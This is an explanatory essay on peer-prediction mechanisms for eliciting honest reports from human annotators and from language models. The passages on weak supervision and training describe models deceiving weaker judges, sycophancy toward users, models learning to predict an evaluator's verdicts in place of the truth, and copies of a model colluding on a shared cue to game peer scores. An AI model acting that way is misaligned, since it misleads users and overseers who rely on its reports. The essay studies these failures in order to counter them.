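Zhang and colleagues found this kind of leftover agreement in tests of five models on two datasets, one of toxicity labels and one of 10,461 comparisons of model responses. Two people's answers still had more in common than a person's and a model's, provided the laboratory used the same model as the copier. The method can therefore discourage simple copying, but it can't rule out more elaborate strategies in which an annotator reads the responses and then combines her own judgment with the model's.

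They also replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or almost always gave the most common label. On the comparison data, a real annotator outscored a cheater 85% of the time under the adjusted rule and 70% of the time under ordinary Correlated Agreement. In the worst tenth of the trials, the rate was 77% or less under the adjusted rule and 43% or less under the ordinary rule, which is worse than guessing. The test treats all the original annotators as honest, and most of its models are now old.

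Better models will make the adjustment harder. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models and 165 online workers repeated text-labelling tasks from published research. The models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another, while the online workers agreed with them less. The adjustment can still be useful when agreement is equal, as in the example above, where people agree with the model as often as with each other (68% of the time). But if the model always identified the better response, readers would have nothing left to earn. A laboratory that wanted only those answers could then get them more cheaply from the model, though it would still need people to learn how their preferences differ.

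### When a minority honestly disagrees

Suppose everyone reads carefully and votes without error, but 70% of annotators belong to group A, who like short responses, and 30% to group B, who like long ones. The short response is listed first in half of the pairs, so half of all votes are for "first" and half for "second", and votes on different pairs agree 50% of the time by chance.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest member of group B matches a random peer 30% of the time and earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If she votes as group A would, she earns 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. Someone who clicks at random earns zero, so a careless annotator scores higher than an honest member of the minority.

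If every member of group B imitates group A, all the votes agree and everyone earns 0.5, but the reward model then overstates the preference for the short response. A Bradley–Terry model trained on honest votes would put the short response ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points ahead, whereas training on unanimous votes would widen that gap as far as the training allowed.

According to Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, earlier work essentially assumed that every agent's signals follow the same distribution, although people differ in taste, judgment and reliability. The comparison mechanisms in the previous section have the same problem. With two responses, the Kendall tau payment gives an honest member of group B −0.4 on average.

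Kong's determinant avoids this problem in this example because squaring gives perfect disagreement the same score as perfect agreement, so a member of group B neither gains nor loses by imitating group A. But if the groups' tastes were unrelated instead of opposite, she would earn nothing from peers in group A by voting honestly, and could again gain by predicting their votes.

Screening annotators by agreement can remove the minority altogether. In the example, an employer who kept only annotators agreeing with their peers at least half the time would dismiss all of group B. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who agreed with one another 76% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers saw 63% agreement among theirs. The higher figure could reflect more careful work, more similar people or easier comparisons.

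### Scoring within groups

If the laboratory knows who belongs to each group, it can score members of group B only against one another. Honest members of both groups then earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a member of group B who imitates group A earns −0.5.

The laboratory must arrange for two members of group B to judge the same pair, because two annotators chosen at random both belong to group B only 9% of the time. It must also find out which group each annotator belongs to. It could ask them, but the relevant groups may not match any question it thinks to ask.

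Agarwal and colleagues instead learn the groups from the reports, by clustering annotators whose reports relate to other people's in similar ways. They then apply a version of Correlated Agreement that accounts for the clusters. Because the clusters are imperfect, an annotator may gain slightly by misreporting, but on real data a few clusters were enough to keep this gain reasonably small. The method learns only patterns of agreement, so annotators who all copy the same chatbot could look like a group with its own tastes.

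Laboratories may also need to pay different rates for different types of question. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) calculated what honest answers to questions about businesses would earn under a chance-corrected mechanism, and found that answers to subjective questions tended to earn less than answers to factual ones. Annotators who can choose their work will avoid the subjective questions unless the laboratory pays more per point for them.

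### Asking for more than a vote

Annotators could also forecast how the others will vote, as in the Bayesian Truth Serum. If everyone knows about the 70–30 split, everyone who reads the responses forecasts the votes correctly. Neither response is more popular than predicted, so every vote has an information score of zero. Members of group B therefore gain nothing by imitating group A, but they have no financial reason to vote honestly either. They still have a reason to read the responses, because the prediction score rewards an accurate forecast. The method also needs many annotators for each pair.

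*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each annotator's labels. The first release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, gave only the average of several annotators' scores, so it is impossible to tell whether the annotators disagreed or all gave middling scores. The paper also recommends collecting ratings of individual responses, because a forced choice between two responses doesn't show how much an annotator likes either. This takes more work per item and, for some multi-task mechanisms, requires more items that both annotators have judged.

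Some annotators have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between votes that express a stable preference, votes that express a weak preference shaped partly by how the question is asked, and votes that express no preference. It argues that developers should ask which kind they have before combining votes. A "no preference" button would help, but the main guarantees of the comparison mechanisms don't cover ties.

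### Annotators who want to steer the model

All the payments so far are designed for annotators who care about what they earn. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that annotators care about how the trained model behaves. Each annotator values certain features of a response. The training method estimates those values from her comparisons, then chooses the behaviour with the highest average value across annotators. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a model she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

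In one of their examples, Ana cares only about accuracy and Ben only about friendliness (the feature names are added here). The model can be balanced, with 0.5 of each, or blunt, with 0.75 accuracy and no friendliness.

| | Balanced | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ana's value if she pretends to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
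| Total with Ana's false reports | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If Ana and Ben both vote honestly, training produces the balanced model. If Ana votes as though she disliked friendliness, training produces the blunt model, which she prefers, but Ben loses more than she gains. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can reduce the model's average value almost to zero, even if all the others are honest.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with no more than 1/k of the best achievable average value, however much data it has. Their proof treats each possible model as a candidate in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two candidates. Following one voter does badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and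 choosing between two fixed candidates does badly if nobody likes either.

This is a worst case, and a better result is possible with an extra assumption. The method estimates each annotator's values and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five annotators give friendliness weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last annotator could raise the average from 1 to 20.4 by claiming a weight of 100, but the median would still be 1. The method then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data, to allow for errors in the estimates.

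Annotators can still gain slightly by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, provided these cover the relevant kinds of behaviour. This also assumes that the model can vary every feature independently, which it can't in Ana and Ben's example, where more accuracy means less friendliness.

The median also sacrifices some quality. With d features, k annotators and n comparisons from each, the loss in average value is at most roughly proportional to

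√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second term comes from errors in the estimates, and doubles when the number of annotators doubles, unless each annotator makes four times as many comparisons.

### Why paying for honesty may not be enough

The laboratory can pay Ana to vote honestly, but a company that wants the model to praise its product might pay her more to lie than she would lose in rewards. Under the bonus-penalty mechanism, with the numbers from the previous section, reversing an honest vote costs her 0.48 points, or about one euro. If 50 of her comparisons mention the product, lying about all of them costs her only about €50, and she can still vote honestly on the rest.

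Higher payments make such a lie cost the annotator more, but the laboratory doesn't know how much influence is worth to the people who want it, and it would have to pay everyone the higher rate. It can make steering the model harder by assigning comparisons at random and spreading each topic over many annotators, so that one person's votes have little effect unless others share her aim.

### Reweighting annotators when the truth arrives

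Some questions do get an answer later. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who judge statements such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors later confirm or refute. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform trains its model on the weighted average. Once the truth is known, it multiplies each worker's weight by

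1 − α × (average squared error),

where α is a small positive number.

The squared error works like the quadratic scoring rule, so a worker gets the highest expected weight by reporting honestly. Other ways of rewarding accuracy may encourage exaggeration. Suppose a worker believes that congestion is 60% likely, and the platform gives a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. His expected weight is 0.3 if he honestly reports 60%, but 0.6 if he claims 80%. Under the squared-error rule, the same exaggeration would raise his expected error from 0.24 to 0.28. Hao and Duan also show that weights based on a method like Dawid and Skene's aren't strategyproof, because workers can look more reliable by siding with the majority.

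Over many rounds, the platform's average error approaches that of the best single worker. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate had more than 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. If the verification is wrong 5% of the time, a worker's best report differs from his true belief by at most five percentage points.

Hao and Duan assume that workers want as much weight as possible, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they want a particular model. A worker who wants a particular model could build up weight by reporting honestly, then use it on the few questions he cares about. Also, no sensor can measure whether people should get short answers or long ones.

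### Whose preferences the model should follow

Even if every vote is honest, the laboratory still has to decide how to handle disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators are in group A, which prefers short responses, and 30% are in group B, which prefers long ones. A model trained to satisfy as many annotators as possible would always give short responses, and group B would never get what it wanted. A model trained to do the best it could for the worse-off group would give short and long responses equally often, so each group would get its preferred kind half the time. The share of annotators who got what they wanted would then drop from 70% to 50%. A personalised model could satisfy everyone, but it would need information about which group each user belonged to.

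*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect several valid judgments, and cites work that treats the choice between such rules as a question of values. A laboratory that chooses to protect the worst-off group also has to know or estimate which annotators belong to the same group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which builds on a training method of this kind, assumes that the developer already knows each annotator's group.

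The 70–30 split also describes only the annotators. If the model's users are evenly divided between the two groups, honest votes from this panel will still favour short responses. To correct this, the laboratory would have to recruit a more representative panel or give group B's votes more weight.

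## Language models as the reporting agents

The mechanisms described so far use only votes, ratings and rankings, because their payments depend on how likely each report is, and a booking site cannot work out how often guests will write a particular paragraph. A language model can estimate how likely a paragraph is because it is trained largely to predict which words come next.

### Scoring written reviews

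Lu and colleagues use a language model to apply the mechanism of Miller and colleagues to text. If Ana and Ben have both reviewed a hotel, Ana scores

log P(Ben's review | Ana's review),

where P is the probability the model gives to Ben's review after reading Ana's. The site shows the model Ana's review and asks what the next guest would write. It then looks up the probability of each successive word of Ben's actual review and adds up the logarithms. If Ana writes that the lift was broken and Ben complains about carrying his suitcase up four floors, her review makes his more predictable and she scores higher.

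The site no longer needs to know the prior, but it has to trust the model's probabilities. If the expected error of those probabilities under the logarithmic rule is at most ε, a guest can gain at most ε by misreporting while the others are honest and careful.

Two reviews can also be similar because they share a style or because both repeat the hotel's website. Lu and colleagues reduce the first problem by having a model rewrite every review as a list of judgments in a standard form. For the second, they also show the predicting model a synopsis, such as the abstract of a paper under review, so that Ana earns little by repeating it. This partly answers Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's objection about low-effort signals, but only where the site knows what the low-effort signal is.

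They tested the scores on reviews of 1,000 restaurants and of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, when few reviewers had access to chatbots. Nobody earned anything. The researchers replaced a real review with a worse one and checked whether the score fell. Deleting every other sentence lowered the average score. So did replacing a human paper review with one written by a model:

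| Replacement | Average loss without the abstract | Average loss with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's review | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5's review | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The score differences varied a lot from paper to paper. If they followed a normal distribution, the human review would outscore GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% with it. That may be enough for payments that average out over many reviews, but the scores are too noisy for grading a single reviewer. The work is also early and used Llama 2 to calculate the probabilities. The test relies on human reviews being better than a model's, which may no longer be true for the best current models.

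### Source, target and expert

A company that trains a very capable model may have nobody who can reliably check its answers. The usual shortcut is to have another model grade them, but a strong model can learn to mislead a weaker judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace the judge's opinion with a peer prediction score. Several models answer the same question, and each takes part in three-way comparisons:

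- The *source* is the model whose answer is being scored.
- The *target* is another model that answered the question.
- The *expert* is a third model, possibly much weaker, that estimates how likely the target's answer is, both before and after reading the source's answer.

The source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Suppose the expert can't solve a maths problem and assigns the target's solution a probability of 20%. If the source's honest working raises this to 40%, the source earns log 2, or 0.69. If a misleading answer lowers it to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Every model takes a turn as source and target, and its score is its average reward as a source.

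The source can't affect the second term, so its incentives are the same as under the mechanism of Miller and colleagues. The expert supplies the beliefs that the site needed under that mechanism. If the expert's probabilities are correct, honest models receive an average score equal to the mutual information between their answers. The expert can also be rewarded using the logarithmic rule, but the experiments used ready-made experts and didn't reward them this way.

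The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, including maths, law and medicine. In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original 8B model answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive. An expert model with 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. The damaged model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a 0.135B or even a 7B judge worked less well.

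However, three of the four copies were honest. The experiment shows that a tiny expert can help pull a dishonest model back towards honest peers, but it doesn't show what would happen if most of the peers were dishonest.

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction did best when the size gap was large, and still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on a witness more than a capable juror does, because the capable juror can work out most of the case alone. A false statement therefore does more damage to the weak juror's predictions and brings the witness a larger penalty.

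Most of these models deceived because a prompt told them to, which is an artificial kind of dishonesty. But the pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

### When the expert's scores mislead

The score's correlation with accuracy varies by subject and can be negative. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Using a larger expert could also make the score less accurate. In one comparison, scores from a 0.5B expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct, but with a 7B expert the correlation was −0.16. A 7B model used as an ordinary judge reached 0.24.

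Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers and choosing the best. This works only if the chosen expert behaves similarly on questions nobody can check.

Their first theorem assumes that all the models share a prior. The second allows different priors if they come from the same population and there are enough participants and experts. The number needed depends on how strongly one answer can affect the probability of another and how far the models' priors can differ. If these two bounds add up to 2 and a question has four possible answers, limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% certainty takes nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the second theorem doesn't explain its success.

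Both theorems also ask whether a model would gain by changing its own answers. Ranking two models by their scores is a different matter. If the expert's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, then

P(target | source) / P(target) = P(source | target) / P(source),

so two models scored only against each other must receive the same amount, even if one is honest and the other is lying. Any gap between them comes from inconsistencies in the expert's probabilities, or from rounds in which a model serves as its own target, which the published algorithm allows. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest one scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant.

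With more than two participants, a model scores well when its answers are related to most of the others' answers, so deception raises a model's score once enough models deceive in similar ways. In groups of four with a 7B expert, honest models scored higher when one member deceived, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three members did. Results were better with a 0.36B expert, though mixed when three members deceived. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

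### The truth serum as a training reward

Peer prediction can also score a model's answers against other answers from the same model. Mytsyk and colleagues use this to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. They give a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it, then sample 64 responses. Each response contains an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would answer "true". The Bayesian Truth Serum then scores the responses against one another.

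The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, all without using the correct answer.

Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. Of the 64 responses, 40 agree and 24 answer "false". If every response forecast that 75% would answer "true", then "true" is less common than expected and earns log(0.625/0.75) = −0.18, while "false" earns log(0.375/0.25) = +0.41, so the update favours "false". If every response had instead forecast 50%, "true" would earn +0.22 and "false" −0.29, and the update would favour the user's mistake.

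The forecasts therefore have to become reasonably accurate before the answers can improve, and the serum's forecast score is meant to make them accurate. Mytsyk and colleagues predicted that sycophancy might rise at first while the forecasts adjusted. It did in four of the five versions of the serum they trained, but they ran each version only once, so this could be chance.

The evaluation used 100 test questions, each asked with and without the user's opinion. After training, the share of answers that changed when the opinion was included fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points. The table compares the main result, in percentage points, with other ways of training the same 3-billion-parameter model. Starting values differed slightly between runs.

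| Training reward or data | Change in answers that switch under pressure | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum, both scores | −19 | +13 |
| Answer score only | +24 | −29 |
| Forecast score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Labelled synthetic examples | −23 | +22 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust serum, fixed total payment | 0 | −5 |

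Without the forecast score, the model collapsed into giving one answer to everything, which supports the theory. The next row does not support it, because the forecast score reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full serum even though it does not depend on the answer. One possible explanation is the prompt's statement that the model would earn a reward for answers that were more common than expected. Another is that responses with good forecasts also tended to have good answers. Mytsyk and colleagues tested neither explanation.

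The labelled examples worked slightly better and used about one eightieth of the computing power, because the serum needs 64 responses to every question. A developer who already has the correct answers therefore has little reason to use the serum. It is more useful where labels are scarce, but the experiment doesn't test it on questions without known answers.

The effect didn't carry over well to other models. On Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the share of answers that switched rose by one to three points, which is within chance variation. Qwen3 had little room to improve because it initially switched only 10% of the time. Phi-3 improved by nine points, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose a version from before it collapsed. In a separate test with five turns of repeated pressure, all five models held their position for longer on average, three of them by a statistically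 significant amount. Each experiment was a single run with one random seed.

### Why the stronger guarantee lost

The robust serum has the strongest guarantee of the three mechanisms because its guarantee holds even in small groups. Peer Truth Serum, which gives larger rewards for matches on rarer answers, has the weakest. In training, however, the robust serum failed, while the original serum and Peer Truth Serum worked.

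Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the deciding factor is a higher reward for rare answers. If most responses follow the user, the few that don't can score higher when they match one another, and GRPO reinforces them. The robust serum rewards a response for helping to predict a peer's vote but gives no extra reward for rarity, so nothing counteracts a group's drift towards the user's view.

A simpler explanation is that noise could have hidden a correct incentive. The robust serum's scores are much noisier because it scores each response with only two others, whereas the original uses all 64. Averaging the robust score over many pairs of peers would test this.

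### When the models share a mistake

In these experiments, the researchers know the correct answers and can check whether honest responses are also accurate. On harder questions, a model may honestly report a false belief. Mytsyk and colleagues state that if the model is wrong, their reward preserves the error.

Suppose four models honestly answer a question that has a tempting wrong answer. Three give the wrong answer and one gives the right one. The expert in Qiu and colleagues' mechanism initially gives the wrong answer a 40% chance and the right one 30%. After seeing one model give the wrong answer, it raises the chance that the next model will do the same to 70% and lowers the chance of the right answer to 15%. After seeing a model give the right answer, it lowers the chance of the wrong one to 20%. Each wrong model then scores 0.56 against each of the two that agree with it and −0.69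 against the one that doesn't, for a total of 0.43. The correct model scores −0.69 against each of the other three, for a total of −2.08. It would have scored 1.68 by giving the wrong answer.

The theorem avoids this result by assuming that models predict their peers' answers using only the shared prior. Under that prior, a model that finds the right answer predicts that its peers will find it too. A model that has learned which mistakes its peers make is in the same position as Ana after she read that the hotel had changed hands.

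Language models often make the same mistakes. On the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute.

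Repeated samples from one model share even more. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated attempts are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes and 64 attempts are worth 3.2. No number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further samples all supported the original mistake in four of the nine errors examined for a DeepSeek model and two of the eight for Claude Sonnet.

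Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without a chain of reasoning and found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which different models' errors were correlated, more strongly among more capable models. If that trend continues, stronger models will add less independent information to a panel than their number suggests.

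Agreement between different models can still be good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had models choose among 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems, and agreement across models beat every other selection method it tested that didn't use the correct answer. The models' errors were much less correlated there. A hard maths problem has many possible wrong answers and models seldom give the same one, whereas in a multiple-choice question the same wrong option can attract them all. This may also be why Qiu and colleagues' scores tracked accuracy in mathematics but not in general knowledge.

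Unlike polling, the truth serum can favor a right answer that only a minority gives. If the models that give it also predict that others will get it wrong, the right answer can be more common than predicted, as with the capital of Pennsylvania. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on a benchmark of common misconceptions. But 64 samples of one model all draw on the same knowledge. If they all give the same false answer and predict that the others will too, each scores zero and training does not change the answer.

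### Labels that predict one another

A related method asks a single model for answers to many questions and looks for a set of answers that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) calls its version Internal Coherence Maximization. The method searches for labels, such as "true" or "false" for each of many statements, that are logically consistent and have high *mutual predictability*. This measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others:

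Σ log P(label i | all the other labels).

The researchers trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using labels found this way, without human supervision. It performed about as well as a version trained with human labels. So agreement among a model's own judgments can be as useful as human feedback, at least for concepts the model has already learned.

The difficulty resembles the problem of low-effort signals in peer prediction. If half of the statements are in formal English, the labels "formal" and "informal" predict one another very well, and the sum doesn't identify truth as the property the developer wants. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that some data may contain features that people can't detect and that stand out to the model more than truth does. It cites an earlier method of this kind that ended up sorting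 statements by such a feature.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that coherence methods don't usually settle on arbitrary nonsense because the pretrained model assigns much higher probability to some coherent sets of answers than to others, and the methods favour the more probable ones. On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining, and the full process is only partly unsupervised. This also means that the methods inherit whatever pretraining got wrong, since a misconception found throughout the training text is both coherent and likely.

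### Answers that no evaluator can check

Developers most want honest answers when a model knows more than they do, and researchers call the problem of getting them *eliciting latent knowledge*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what feedback can achieve. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most likely.

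In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's feedback to report whether computer code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, the model could earn full marks either by reporting its own best judgment of the code or by predicting the engineer's verdict. The two strategies differ later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. A model that predicts verdicts, which they call an *evaluation simulator*, will report that this code is correct.

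The theorem shows that a training method that selects models only by their performance in training may produce the simulator even when all the feedback was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that maximizes the reward is a simulator.

Friedl and colleagues first prove a general result about any training that can't distinguish between two goals. It applies to peer prediction, although they don't analyse that method and its scores aren't a simple right-or-wrong verdict. A model trained on peer scores could learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer best predicts its peers' answers. These two rules give the same answer as long as the model's beliefs are its best guide to its peers' answers, but they differ when the model recognises a mistake its peers share, as in the example with four models.

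The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others that score equally well, because they start from a pretrained model and change it gradually. If the starting model already tends to report its beliefs, it may keep doing so after small updates. The proof only rules out certainty based on behaviour alone, and Friedl and colleagues suggest researching feedback that draws on what happens inside the model.

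### What an equilibrium means in training

Equilibrium analysis assumes that agents, like Ana, compare their options and pick the best one. A training update instead raises the probability of responses that scored well in the current group. Its effect therefore depends on which responses scored well there, not on how honest responses would score if everyone were honest.

In the example of the 64 responses, the update favoured the user's mistake when the forecasts were wrong, even though the serum makes honesty an equilibrium. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group with accurate forecasts, honest responses earn more on average than sycophantic ones. They add that this doesn't prove that training reduces sycophancy, and that sycophantic responses can still earn more on individual questions.

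The responses also all come from one model, so each update changes every "agent" at once and none can deviate alone. The model can therefore get stuck in unanimity for a different reason than the hotel guests, who lost money if they departed from a unanimous "good" vote. In GRPO, a unanimous group with matching forecasts has no departures to compare, so every response scores zero and the model doesn't change. Training may also have rewarded the move toward unanimity, because an answer that spreads faster than the forecasts adjust remains surprisingly common.

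How honest the model is before training matters for the same reason. The serum gives the same score to honest answers and to answers that swap "true" and "false" throughout. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid the swap because an ordinary chatbot starts out mostly honest, and every mixture of the two strategies scores lower than either one alone. A model that started out mostly deceptive would lack this protection. The convergence theorem of Feng and colleagues covers only two agents choosing among four fixed strategies, so it doesn't settle whether training would avoid the swap.

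Qiu and colleagues' training is closer to the textbook case. They first collected all the answers and scores from fixed models, then trained one model on them. Its peers couldn't adapt to it, so the models couldn't drift together. They could if a developer repeatedly trained several models on one another's scores.

Suppose a question has four possible answers that the expert considers equally likely. The models all choose by the first letter of the question, and the expert has learned that they always agree. Each model then earns log 4 = 1.39, the highest average possible, without trying to answer the question. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it compares honesty only with rules that alter a model's own answer. People would have to arrange such a scheme in advance or arrive at it by chance, but copies of one model wouldn't need to communicate, because the same weights respond to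 the same cue in the same way. Shuffling the answer options separately for each model would break some of these rules, but the models could still coordinate using a cue in the question's meaning.

Rewarding a model in training also differs from paying people, because the model is meant to stay honest after the rewards stop. Friedl and colleagues point out that mechanism design takes an agent's preferences as given and arranges for honesty to serve them. For example, an auctioneer who wants honest bids has to hand over the object at the end. Training tries to change the agent itself. Once a company releases a chatbot, nobody compares its answers with 63 others before the user reads them. A developer can test whether honesty persists by hiding questions with known answers among new kinds of task, including some where the model's usual peers are known to be wrong.
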